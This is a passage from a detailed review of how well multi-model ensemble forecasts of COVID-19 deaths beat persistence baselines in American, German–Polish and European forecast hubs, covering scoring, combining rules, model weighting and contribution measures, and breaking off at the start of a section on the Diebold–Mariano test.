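Cramer and colleagues also divided the period into four phases: spring 2020, summer 2020, winter 2020–21 and Delta. Only four models beat the baseline at both one and four weeks in at least three phases: the ensemble, GT-DeepCOVID, Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes. The ensemble did so in all three phases for which it qualified; it had submitted forecasts for only four weeks of the spring phase, too few to be included. This is encouraging, but three waves of one disease are a small sample of the situations in which forecasts might be needed.

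The ensemble was least accurate when deaths were high or changing quickly. Its worst average WIS at one week ahead was 72.7, in the week ending 16 January 2021, when national deaths peaked. Nine of the 26 other models that covered the same places did better that week. At four weeks ahead, its worst score was 111.7, in the week ending 5 December 2020, as the winter wave was building. Fifteen of 26 models did better that week.

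Cramer and colleagues examined state forecasts during the summer 2020 wave in the South and Southwest, the autumn 2020 wave in the upper Midwest, the Alpha wave in Michigan and the Delta wave. Like the other models, the ensemble usually predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling, especially at four weeks. Its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes in North Dakota and Florida. They contained at least 95% in Louisiana and Michigan, but only because they were very wide.

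So the ensemble could beat persistence during a wave and still forecast the wave poorly. If deaths rise from 1,000 to 2,000 in four weeks, a forecast of 1,400 has 40% less error than persistence, which would forecast 1,000. Hospitals that prepared for the amount of severe illness implied by 1,400 deaths would still be badly short of beds.

### Why selected turning points mislead

Part of the tendency to forecast too low when deaths rise and too high when they fall would appear even in the best possible forecasts. Suppose deaths stand at 1,000, and next week's count is equally likely to be 800 or 1,200. Nobody can know which, so 1,000 is a reasonable forecast. If an analyst later separates the weeks in which deaths rose from those in which they fell, every forecast will be 200 too low in the first group and 200 too high in the second, even though there is no bias over all weeks.

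Cramer and colleagues picked states with unusually severe or early waves, then set the start of each wave near the first increase and the end after the steep decline. A severe wave is one that rose for longer than most people expected, so choosing severe waves tends to select forecasts that were too low. This probably doesn't fully explain the low forecasts, because a forecaster who has been too low for several weeks can see it and adjust, and the models didn't adjust enough.

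Scoring only the turning points can also reward the wrong model. If a state reports 1,000 deaths a week for 45 weeks and 1,500 a week for another five, a model that always predicts 1,500 has an MAE of 450 over the whole period, compared with 50 for a model that always predicts 1,000. But when only the five high weeks are scored, the first model has an MAE of zero and the second has an MAE of 500. Cramer and colleagues warn of this problem and note that it's difficult to design a score that handles both situations well.

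A fairer test would choose weeks based on what forecasters knew at the time. For example, an analyst could score every forecast made after two weeks of rising cases, whether or not deaths then rose.

### After October 2021

The evaluation ends just before the Omicron wave and the hub's switch to a weighted median of ten models. The organizers chose and weighted these models by their WIS over the previous 12 weeks. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) examines this approach. After the switch, the hub made official death forecasts for about 68 weeks, until its death ensembles ended in March 2023. The figure of 0.66 doesn't cover those 68 weeks, which are nearly as many as the 73 that Cramer and colleagues scored.

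American hubs still produce ensembles, but for outcomes other than deaths. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026), updated on 16 October, covers hospital admissions and the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19. That week, 12 groups contributed 13 forecasts of admissions and three groups contributed four forecasts of emergency visits. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) lists 46 forecasts from 36 groups in mid-November. CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026), which began in April, covers admissions and emergency visits for respiratory syncytial virus.

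CDC's *Behind the Model* explains why the agency forecasts hospital admissions for COVID-19. Hospitals report admissions widely, there are usually enough of them to forecast, and hospitals can respond to a surge by adding staff or delaying elective surgery. Deaths are rarer, and most states' death counts would now be closer to Vermont's than to California's in January 2021. With counts that small, even a good ensemble might have little room to improve on persistence.

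The results for deaths may not carry over to hospital admissions. Admissions come sooner after infection, so forecasters have less early information. When the hub cut back its case forecasts in September 2021, it also limited its official admissions forecasts to 14 days. CDC reports that the current COVID-19 ensemble's WIS is consistently low compared with the individual models', but this does not show whether the ensemble beats persistence.

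## Real-time forecasts in Germany, Poland and 32 European countries

European hubs used the American approach to forecast deaths in other countries, and their ensembles also beat persistence. In the first test, the organizers recorded most of their methods before anyone submitted a forecast, which removed much of the opportunity to adjust them in hindsight.

### A protocol filed in advance

The organizers of the German and Polish hub deposited a study protocol in a public registry on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) covers the first ten weeks, which ended on 19 December. The second part, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022), covers forecasts from 11 January to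 29 March 2021.

The protocol specified WIS as the main score, the median ensemble as the main ensemble and persistence as the baseline. A team that skipped a week received the worst score of any other forecast for the same target, so teams could not gain by skipping difficult weeks.

The organizers could remove implausible forecasts from the ensemble by hand, but the scores barely changed when they rebuilt the autumn ensembles with every forecast, including late ones. They also added two baselines that were not in the protocol, both more demanding than the naive one. One extrapolates the latest growth rate, so if deaths rise from 500 to 600, it predicts 720 and then 864. In the second study, it did so only after two rises or two falls in a row, and otherwise repeated the last count. The other is exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method that gives recent weeks the most weight.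 The ensemble included the smoothing forecast in most weeks of the autumn.

Teams could use data up to Monday and submit forecasts until Tuesday afternoon. They could therefore see two of the seven daily counts for the first target week, whereas the persistence baseline repeated the last full week. The two extra days of data gave the models a small advantage at one week but should matter much less at two.

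### Deaths in Germany and Poland

Each cell shows the MAE followed by the average WIS. The last column shows how often the ensemble's 95% interval contained the outcome.

| Deaths | Ensemble | Persistence | Extrapolation | Smoothing | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autumn 2020** | | | | | |
| Germany, 1 week | 200 / 135 | 479 / 263 | 202 / 134 | 238 / 190 | 8 of 10 |
| Germany, 2 weeks | 334 / 216 | 835 / 510 | 383 / 246 | 624 / 415 | 7 of 9 |
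| Poland, 1 week | 215 / 148 | 437 / 275 | 408 / 286 | 546 / 339 | 10 of 10 |
| Poland, 2 weeks | 471 / 289 | 834 / 529 | 996 / 702 | 1,371 / 856 | 9 of 9 |
| **Early 2021** | | | | | |
| Germany, 1 week | 232 / 150 | 411 / 277 | 456 / 269 | 406 / 263 | 12 of 12 |
| Germany, 2 weeks | 376 / 225 | 780 / 525 | 806 / 490 | 851 / 601 | 12 of 12 |
| Poland, 1 week | 162 / 103 | 258 / 167 | 269 / 190 | 300 / 232 | 12 of 12 |
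| Poland, 2 weeks | 193 / 137 | 416 / 275 | 404 / 284 | 467 / 362 | 12 of 12 |

The ensemble's MAE was lower than persistence's in all eight rows, by 37% to 60%. For comparison, the American ensemble's national MAE was 29% lower at one week and 45% lower at two. The eight rows come from only four short series, so they provide much less evidence than eight independent tests would.

The hub's persistence forecast had prediction intervals of the same width at every horizon, and they were much too narrow at two weeks. In Germany in the autumn, its two-week 95% intervals contained only five of nine outcomes. These narrow intervals could have given the ensemble an unfair lead on WIS, but the ensemble's percentage lead on WIS was about the same as its lead on MAE, or smaller.

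The ensemble's lead over persistence in Germany that autumn is less impressive than it looks, because deaths rose fairly steadily and persistence never predicts a rise. Extrapolation was as accurate as the ensemble there at one week. Its WIS was one point lower, the only case in these two studies' one- and two-week results where a baseline beat the ensemble on deaths. In Poland, however, extrapolation's one-week MAE was almost twice the ensemble's, and at two weeks it did worse than persistence. Extrapolation fits a steady rise but overshoots when growth slows. The ensemble did well in both countries without anyone having to know beforehand which baseline would suit each.

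The ensemble didn't clearly beat the best individual models in the autumn. In Germany, EpiNow2 had a lower one-week MAE (180) than the ensemble, and in Poland so did MOCOS-agent1 (194), an agent-based model from Wrocław.

Most models predicted too few German deaths in late November and December. Total cases had leveled off, and several models predicted that deaths would too, but cases kept rising in the oldest age groups. Most of the models did not account for age, and Bracher and colleagues suggest that their forecasts were too low because they relied on total cases.

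### Changes of direction

In early 2021, the ensemble's mean absolute error was 40% to 53% lower than that of extrapolation, although German deaths fell for almost the whole period. Bracher and colleagues conclude that the models had some success in predicting departures from the previous trend.

The forecasts around turning points support this, but the ensemble often got the timing wrong. On 4 January it predicted that German deaths would start to fall, two weeks before they did. After an unexpectedly large increase the following week, it predicted a further rise, then went back to predicting a fall. The organizers had already excluded the 4 January forecast from the scores because they expected irregular reporting over the holidays. In late March the ensemble again predicted a turn too early, this time a rise, which was shorter than it had forecast. In Poland it predicted on 22 February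 that deaths would stop falling, which they did in early March, but its central forecast was wrong about how long the rise would last.

Persistence can't predict any of these changes in direction, so a forecast that gets the direction right but the week of the change wrong will still often beat it at a two-week horizon.

### Why the German and Polish studies focused on two weeks

The protocol included forecasts three and four weeks ahead, but Bracher and colleagues moved those results to a supplement. The American hub had originally chosen horizons of one to four weeks for deaths, because new restrictions take weeks to affect deaths. The German and Polish organizers extended the same horizons to cases in summer 2020, when there were few infections and the rules seldom changed. By autumn, governments were tightening restrictions, and case forecasts beyond two weeks depended on decisions they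 had not yet made. Most models assumed the rules would stay the same, so their longer forecasts were closer to scenario projections.

This reasoning applies much less to deaths. In the autumn study, the ensemble and several of its component models beat persistence on deaths up to three or even four weeks ahead. But the study lasted ten weeks, so it included only seven four-week-ahead forecasts for each country.

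The second study pooled both periods, giving 19 four-week forecasts per country. The death ensemble clearly beat the baselines, and its prediction intervals had close to the intended coverage even at four weeks. It also beat the individual models, except at four weeks in Poland, where a forecast that averaged the judgments of experts and volunteers did better.

### The European hub

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) supported a larger hub from March 2021. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the hub's first 52 weeks, from 8 March 2021 to 7 March 2022. This period includes the Delta wave, the arrival of Omicron and most of the vaccination campaign. Teams submitted 48 models for 32 countries, and the evaluation compared 29 of them with the ensemble.

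The best-known result is that the ensemble did better than 91% of the forecasts of deaths. This is a percentage of 763 average scores from 20 models, where each score averages one model's weekly forecasts for one country and one horizon. The figure doesn't include a comparison with persistence.

An ensemble can outperform every other model and still do worse than persistence. This was a concern for the European models, whose median relative WIS across cases and deaths was 1.04, slightly worse than persistence.

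The ensemble did beat persistence, however, with a median relative WIS for deaths across the countries of 0.69 at one week and 0.76 at four. For cases and deaths together, the middle half of its scores lay between 0.61 and 0.88, so it beat persistence in at least three quarters of the combinations of country, horizon and outcome.

Reporting backlogs probably contributed less to this lead than they did in the United States. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues removed forecasts from the week of any count that a later release changed by more than 5%, and from the week after it. This excluded many of the weeks in which persistence would have repeated a bad number, but backlogs that nobody corrected stayed in the data.

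The hub used a mean ensemble for the first 20 weeks, then switched to a median because a few extreme forecasts had made the ranges extremely wide. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues later recalculated both versions for the whole year. The table shows each version's average score relative to persistence.

| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deaths**, median ensemble | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
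| **Deaths**, mean ensemble | 1.81 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 0.84 |
| **Cases**, median ensemble | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| **Cases**, mean ensemble | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.12 |

The median and mean ensembles combined the same forecasts, but at one week the median ensemble's score for deaths was 39% lower than the persistence baseline's, while the mean ensemble's was 81% higher. One wildly wrong forecast can greatly distort a mean of about six models, and an average over all countries and weeks includes the resulting error in full. The official ensemble's score of 0.69 is a median across countries, so a few very bad forecasts would hardly affect it.

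There is less evidence on deaths after March 2022. In *Predicting subnational incidence of COVID-19 cases and deaths in EU countries*, Robert, Chapman and colleagues (2024) compared their model with the hub's death forecasts for Italy, Czechia and France between October 2022 and April 2023. The hub produced no ensemble for parts of that period.

### Why deaths held up better than cases

The official European ensemble's relative WIS for cases rose from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four, so most of its advantage over persistence disappeared. For deaths it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. The case forecasts also became overconfident at longer horizons, while the 95% intervals for deaths remained about right.

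The German and Polish studies show the same contrast within two weeks. These are the ensemble's relative MAEs, calculated from the published errors:

| | Deaths, 1 week | Deaths, 2 weeks | Cases, 1 week | Cases, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, autumn 2020 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 1.15 |
| Poland, autumn 2020 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Germany, early 2021 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
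| Poland, early 2021 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The ensemble's advantage on cases always shrank from the one-week to the two-week horizon, while its advantage on deaths grew in three of the four rows. In Germany in autumn 2020, persistence beat the ensemble on two-week case forecasts, with an MAE of 32,690 against 37,620. Cases leveled off in November, as persistence predicts, while many models forecast continued growth. When Bracher and colleagues pooled both periods, the case ensemble did not beat persistence on WIS at three and four weeks. Its four-week 95% intervals contained only 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland.

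They attribute the difference to the fact that death forecasts can use cases and hospital admissions, which change direction before deaths do. Case forecasts had no comparably good early signal, so most models extended the current trend unless someone had adjusted them for a coming restriction or variant. German cases were falling until the Alpha variant reversed the trend in late February 2021. On 15 February, only one model predicted an upturn, and it had previously predicted upturns that didn't happen.

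Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues point out that one COVID-19 infection typically leads to the next in less than a week. A four-week case forecast therefore spans at least four rounds of transmission, and a small error in the growth rate compounds. If a model overestimates the weekly growth factor by 10%, its forecast is 46% too high after four weeks.

They also argue that deaths fluctuate less than cases because the delay from infection to death varies so much. Suppose a country has 10,000 cases a week, 1% of patients die, and the deaths from each week's cases are spread over four weeks in shares of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. If cases double for one week, weekly deaths rise from 100 to a peak of only 130.

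This smoothing also helps persistence, so it can't by itself explain why the ensemble continued to do better. The early signal from cases is a better explanation, because it was available only to the ensemble.

"Stable" also refers only to the comparison with persistence. The forecasts got worse at longer horizons. In Germany in the autumn, for example, the ensemble's MAE rose from 200 deaths at one week to 334 at two. The European ensemble's lead over the baseline in forecasting deaths didn't grow with the horizon, whereas the American ensemble's did. This may be partly because the European figure is a median across countries, which counts Liechtenstein as much as Germany, while the American averages gave large states more weight.

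### Few models and low counts

Many European ensembles were small. The 763 scores for deaths average out to about six models for each country and horizon, compared with the roughly 40 that forecast American deaths each week in 2021. Every ensemble had at least three models.

Six models may be enough. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, built median ensembles from the hub's forecasts for Germany, Poland, Czechia, the United Kingdom and France, using every possible combination of models that had enough forecasts in common. A pool of eight models, for example, gives 70 different ensembles of four. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more models beat persistence at one and two weeks, for both cases and deaths. Most of the improvement came by the third or fourth model, which fits the theoretical result that the first few models remove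 most of the error that averaging can remove. Larger ensembles also differed less from one another, so it mattered less which models took part.

Becker and colleagues chose those five countries because they had the most models. All five are fairly populous, so the result provides little evidence about places with few deaths.

In regional forecasts from early 2021, the ensemble's mean absolute error across the 16 German states was 29 deaths at one week and 36 at two, against 38 and 57 for the persistence baseline. Across the 16 Polish regions it was 20 and 26, against 26 and 34. These reductions of 23% to 37% are smaller than the 37% to 54% in the national forecasts for the same weeks. The American ensemble's lead was also smaller in the states than nationally, as noise makes up less of the national count.

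Only three models covered the Polish regions, and two of them had a worse WIS for deaths than persistence at both horizons.

| Polish regions, WIS for deaths | 1 week | 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| USC-SIkJalpha | 13 | 18 |
| EpiNow2 | 18 | 33 |
| ITWW-county_repro | 38 | 44 |
| Persistence | 17 | 23 |
| Median ensemble | 13 | 17 |

The ensemble matched the one good model without anyone having to identify that model first. However, these averages are measured in deaths, so larger regions dominate them, and the ensemble could have done worse than persistence in the smallest regions.

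### Differences between models

If some kinds of model were reliably better, a hub with few teams could recruit teams that use them. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* (Sherratt, Grah and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences in 181,851 predictions of cases and deaths from 47 models, submitted to the European hub over two years. It compared agent-based models, which simulate individual people, with transmission models, purely statistical models, and mixtures of the last two.

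Because teams chose what to forecast, a raw comparison would favor those with easy targets. Sherratt, Grah and colleagues scored the forecasts on the logarithms of the counts, then used a regression to adjust for the country, the date, the state of the epidemic and the horizon. The raw scores differed between types of model, but the adjusted scores showed little systematic difference. The regression left much of the variation between individual models unexplained.

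Becker and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit from mixing different types of model in an ensemble. Models of different types can still make the same mistakes, especially if they use the same data, so this finding is consistent with the theory that less similar errors cancel better. Becker and colleagues also had few single-type ensembles for comparison.

Models that forecast only one country did slightly better than those that forecast several, but Sherratt, Grah and colleagues call this a weak signal. Local knowledge could plausibly help most when the data are unusual. On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 old cases to its record. Only two teams, MOCOS and MIMUW, both based in Poland, took the change into account.

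An earlier draft of the study, on deaths alone, allows a rough check of this idea. In *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, Sherratt, Grah and colleagues first left out weeks with anomalous data and then put them back, which added 9,864 scores. In one version of the analysis, the p-value for the difference between single-country and multi-country models fell from 0.39 to 0.02. But that version didn't allow for lasting differences between individual models, so it treated thousands of forecasts from the same few teams as separate evidence. The main analysis did allow for those differences and showed no effect with or without the anomalous weeks.

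## Experiments that recombine the same forecasts

In Europe, the median of the death forecasts beat persistence but the mean of the same forecasts mostly did not, so the combining rule can matter a lot. Several groups have run similar experiments on the American hub's archive, changing the combining rule, the weights or the set of models.

### Means, medians and trimmed means

In *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, Taylor and Taylor compared rules for combining forecasts from 60 models over 84 weeks, from June 2020 to January 2022. The forecasts covered the nation and 51 states. Taylor and Taylor used the first ten weeks only for training, then tested the rules on the remaining 74 weeks, extending the training period by one week at a time.

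Symmetric trimming drops the same number of high and low values for each quantile and averages the rest. Inverse-score weights are proportional to one divided by a model's past interval score, and the tuned version raises these weights to the power that would have worked best so far. "Previous best" uses only the model with the best record in each place. It resembles the winner-takes-all rule in the search-data ensemble, but uses each model's full record instead of the last 15 weeks.

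The table shows each rule's average WIS over the four horizons. The state averages are calculated from the published figures for high-, medium- and low-mortality states.

| Combining rule | States: WIS | States: ratio to median | Nation: ratio to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 34.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 39.0 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Symmetric trimming | 38.3 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Inverse-score weights | 37.8 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
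| Tuned inverse-score weights | 34.7 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Previous best | 42.4 | 1.23 | 1.16 |

No rule clearly beat the median in the states, and relying on one model did worst of the six rules. When every place is weighted equally, the median's advantage over the mean shrinks to about 7%.

Taylor and Taylor did not compare the rules with persistence, but their results can be roughly converted. The hub's ensemble, which was mostly a median, had a relative WIS of 0.61 up to October 2021. Applying the ratios in the table to that score gives about 0.69 for the mean and 0.75 for the previous best model. So all six rules probably beat persistence on state deaths, and the choice between them mattered less than it did in Europe.

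In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues found that the mean and median ensembles scored about the same in most weeks, but that the mean occasionally failed badly. On 15 February 2021, just after Ohio reported a backlog of deaths, the models' forecasts for the state differed by several orders of magnitude. A week later, the spike had disappeared from the latest week because those deaths had been reassigned to earlier dates.

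Taylor and Taylor also report that even the best of 27 individual models had a WIS 39% worse than the mean ensemble's. This is hard to reconcile with the hub's own evaluation, in which Cramer and colleagues found two models within about 5% of the hub's ensemble. The comparison between combining rules doesn't depend on the 39% figure.

### Weights based on past scores

In Taylor and Taylor's results, the tuned weights were 9% better than the median for national deaths, but this advantage didn't last. On the national series, they were 20% better than the mean in the first half of the test and 13% worse in the second. Over all places, they went from 6% better than the mean to 3% worse, even though they had more training data by then. The median was better than the mean in both halves, by 8% and 2%.

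The weights may also have benefited from information that was unavailable when the forecasts were made, because Taylor and Taylor scored forecasts against death counts as published in January 2022 and apparently used the same counts for training.

Ray and colleagues avoided this problem in their own test. They tried many rules from late July 2020 to April 2021, chose a few by 3 May 2021, and left them unchanged for forecasts up to 14 March 2022. Each week's training used only the counts available at the time and only target weeks that were already over, so the selection rule couldn't use future errors.

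The trained ensemble took the ten models with the lowest relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks. If $s_m$ is model $m$'s relative WIS, its weight is

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta s_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta s_j}}$$

With $\theta = 0$, all models count equally, and a larger $\theta$ gives more weight to models with lower (better) scores. For example, three models with scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 get weights of 47%, 32% and 21% with $\theta = 2$, and 67%, 24% and 9% with $\theta = 5$. Each week, the program used the $\theta$ that would have given the ensemble the lowest WIS over the training window. The ensemble forecast was the weighted median of the models' forecasts, roughly the value with half of the total weight below it.

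For American deaths, the weighted median had a lower average WIS than the plain median in both the development period and the later test, and it did better in nearly every week. Ray and colleagues show the size of the gain in a chart but don't give a percentage. They tried other training windows and separate weights for each horizon or quantile, but found no strong and consistent improvement.

Training worked for deaths because some models' past scores helped predict their later performance. Although 34 different models appeared in the top ten over the whole period, Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes performed consistently well. The trained ensemble also often anticipated changes in the direction of the trend, presumably because the best death models made good use of case data.

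Colonna, Nane and colleagues, in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, tested a different way of weighting models on four-week death forecasts for 2021. They compared three ensembles in 49 states: the hub's median, an equally weighted average of 22 models' probabilities, and a weighted average of the same probabilities. In each state, a model's weight depended mainly on its calibration (how well the outcomes matched its probabilities) and less on how narrow its ranges were. Models below a cutoff got no weight.

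The performance-weighted ensemble had the least bias. In the median state, outcomes were about 3% above its forecasts on average, compared with 11% for the hub's median. But large misses in opposite directions can cancel out in this measure, so a forecast that is double the outcome one week and half of it the next has no bias. The typical spread of the misses was a factor of 2.02 with performance weights and 1.59 with equal weights. This isn't surprising, since the weights rewarded reliable ranges, not accurate central predictions.

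The performance-weighted ensemble looked much better calibrated. A calibration test at the 5% level rejected its ranges in none of the 49 states, compared with 12 states for the hub median and almost three quarters for the equally weighted ensemble. Averaging probabilities makes forecasts wider, as *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (2026) also explains, so the equally weighted ensemble's ranges were probably too wide.

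However, Colonna and colleagues describe no separate training period, and the weights appear to come from the same 2021 outcomes they used for the test. If so, the perfect record is poor evidence that the method would have worked in real time. They also don't report the ratio of any ensemble's error to persistence's error.

### How many models are enough

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, built median ensembles from every combination of models. For deaths they had ten models, including the hub's persistence baseline, which gave 1,023 combinations. The training period ran from 2 November 2020 to 8 November 2021. The test period ran from 15 November 2021 to 7 November 2022 and included the first Omicron wave.

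In the test, every ensemble of four or more models beat the baseline. The same was true for COVID-19 cases and hospital admissions and for two measures of flu. These scores are averages over all places, dates and horizons. The ten models came from teams that submitted at least 90% of possible forecasts for two years, and these teams may have been better than most.

Using more than four models improved accuracy little on average, but it made the result depend less on which models were included. For flu hospital admissions, Fox and colleagues found that going from four models to seven improved the average score by only 2% but narrowed the interquartile range of scores across combinations by 56.5%. Becker and colleagues found much the same pattern for deaths in their European experiment.

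### Choosing members by past rank

Fox and colleagues also tested two ways of choosing a small ensemble. One ranks the individual models by their scores in the training period and takes the top few. The other scores every possible group of a given size and takes the group that did best together. The appendix to their paper gives the results for each outcome:

| | Individual rank matched or beat a random group | Group rank matched or beat a random group | Average gain from ranking groups instead of individuals |
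|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths | 64% | 83% | 1.3% |
| COVID-19 cases | 33% | 71% | 11.9% |
| COVID-19 hospital admissions | 87% | 89% | 1.5% |
| Flu hospital admissions | 72% | 97% | 8.1% |

For deaths, past rank was a useful but far from reliable guide to choosing models. Ranking groups of models instead of individual models made the score anywhere from 2.9% worse to 5.7% better, depending on the size of the ensemble. For cases, choosing the best-ranked individual models was worse than choosing at random.

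Ranking groups of models makes sense in theory, because the four models with the best individual records may all make the same mistakes. But it becomes impractical as the number of models grows. Ten models form 210 groups of four, and 40 models form 91,390, some of which will have good records by luck.

### Measuring one model's contribution

A simpler way to find out whether a model is useful is to leave it out and see what happens. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, define a model's contribution to a forecast as

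$$\phi_i = \text{WIS}_{\text{without } i} - \text{WIS}_{\text{with } i}$$

A positive number means that the model improved the ensemble. The same calculation works with absolute error. Suppose five models predict 800, 900, 950, 1,000 and 1,900 deaths, and 1,080 people die. The mean forecast is 1,110, which is off by 30. Without the highest forecast, the mean is 912.5, which is off by 167.5. The model that made the highest forecast therefore contributes 137.5, although its own error of 820 is by far the largest. The most accurate model, which predicted 1,000, contributes only 27.5.

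If the mean forecast of $n-1$ models is $a$ deaths too low, adding another model improves the mean as long as that model's forecast is less than $a$ too low or less than $(2n-1)a$ too high. For example, if the mean of nine models is 20 deaths too low, a tenth improves it if its forecast is less than 20 too low or less than 380 too high.

A very inaccurate forecast helped in this way in Massachusetts for the week ending 25 December 2021. Four weeks earlier, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had made the worst of nine forecasts, with a WIS of 123.4 compared with 20.4 for Karlen-pypm. But it was the only one that was too high, so it contributed most to the ensemble.

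Over longer periods, accurate models usually contribute more to an ensemble. Kim and colleagues calculated how much each model contributed to a mean ensemble of ten death models in the 50 states, over 109 weeks from November 2020 to November 2022. The table shows their results with missing forecasts excluded.

| Model | Average WIS | Contribution to full ensemble | Average contribution to all groups |
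|---|---|---|---|
| Karlen-pypm | 33.1 | 1.54 | 4.37 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 38.0 | 0.60 | 2.78 |
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 0.71 | 2.81 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 42.3 | 0.10 | 1.74 |
| CU-select | 46.4 | 0.39 | 1.98 |
| USC-SIkJalpha | 50.0 | 0.41 | 1.65 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 50.3 | −0.46 | 0.37 |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | 50.6 | 0.12 | 1.44 |
| Hub baseline | 52.1 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| PSI-DRAFT | 64.2 | −0.31 | −0.63 |

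USC-SIkJalpha contributed four times as much as MOBS-GLEAM_COVID despite a clearly worse score. This may be because MOBS-GLEAM_COVID and UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM, judging by their names, share an underlying model, so removing one loses little information.

The last column uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. It adds the model to each of the 511 possible groups of the others and averages the improvement so that each group size counts equally. These numbers are higher because it's easier to improve a small group than one that already has nine members. Computation roughly doubles with each extra model, so Kim and colleagues recommend this method mainly for fewer than about ten models.

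Including the persistence baseline made the full ensemble worse. Fox and colleagues note that the hub's official ensemble also included the baseline, although one forecast among 40 has little influence on a median.

How researchers treat missing forecasts can change the results. When Kim and colleagues gave every missing forecast the worst score for its target, the contributions of MOBS-GLEAM_COVID and RobertWalraven-ESG became negative too. Kim, Shandross and colleagues (2026) released *modelimportance*, software that calculates both measures from hub data and lets users choose how to handle missing forecasts. Its example data are flu hospital admissions.

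### When training pays and when it adds risk

The weights that improved American death forecasts made case forecasts worse. In the test from May 2021, the weighted median's average WIS for cases was about 2,400 higher than the plain median's. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the hub to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and the trained ensemble then gave it more weight. But the model kept predicting growth as the wave ended, and within a few weeks it had the worst score in the hub. Something similar happened with JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave.

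A 12-week record of accuracy is misleading when different models do well in different phases of a wave. Ray and colleagues calculated in hindsight the best weights for each week and found that they were only weakly related to the best weights for the following week.

Ray and colleagues also tested limits on the weight of any one model, using forecasts up to January 2022. A limit of 20% or 30% greatly improved the case forecasts, mostly near the peaks. For deaths, limits of 30% or more made little difference because the trained ensemble rarely gave one model that much weight. A limit of 10%, which is the same as equal weights for the top ten models, didn't help with cases or deaths. The hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022. This was a sensible precaution, although Ray and colleagues chose it after seeing the failures it was meant to prevent.

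Ray and colleagues also applied the same method unchanged to the European hub from May 2021 to March 2022, and it did worse than the plain median on both outcomes, even deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so an ensemble of the ten best models overall had few members in many places.

Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing models separately for each of five countries, from March 2021 to March 2022. Each week they picked the best three, five, eight or ten models by their scores over the previous four weeks, leaving out forecasts whose outcomes were not yet known. They combined these models with equal or inverse-score weights. The resulting ensembles usually scored about the same as the median of all available models, with a relative score near 1. For deaths, they did worse more often than better and had their largest losses. Selection did even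 less well in countries with fewer models.

Ray and colleagues suggest letting the weights depend on whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2026) tested a similar idea on hospital admissions. An ensemble that ranked models separately for different rates of transmission beat traditional ensembles. But the outbreaks were artificial and spread through populations with no immunity, so this is weak evidence about deaths in later waves of a real epidemic.

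For a new epidemic, the median of at least four models is the safest choice. Weighting the models by past scores is worth trying after about 12 weeks of scores, provided that the same models keep doing well and most of them forecast every location. American death forecasts met these conditions in 2021, but American case forecasts and European death forecasts did not. Even when weighting helps, the gain is likely to be small compared with the median's improvement over the persistence baseline, so a hub with few models would probably benefit more from recruiting another team.

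## Significance tests on short death series

An ensemble can beat a baseline by luck, especially over a few months of a single epidemic. Coroneo and colleagues tested for this using national death forecasts from the American hub. At three and four weeks ahead, the hub's ensemble was significantly more accurate than a simple fitted curve from June to October 2020, but not from November 2020 to March 2021. At one week, the curve was more accurate in both periods. This is surprising because the ensemble beat persistence at one week in other evaluations. A problem with the death totals probably explains part of the discrepancy.

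### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. For each week, it takes the loss differential, which is the baseline's loss minus the ensemble's. With absolute error as the loss, this is

$$d_t = |e_t^{\text{baseline}}| - |e_t^{\text{ensemble}}|$$

A positive number means that the ensemble was closer that week. The null hypothesis is that the expected differential is zero, and the test statistic is

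$$\text{DM} = \frac{\sqrt{T}\,\bar{d}}{\hat{\sigma}} \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{M-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{M}\right)\hat{\gamma}_j$$

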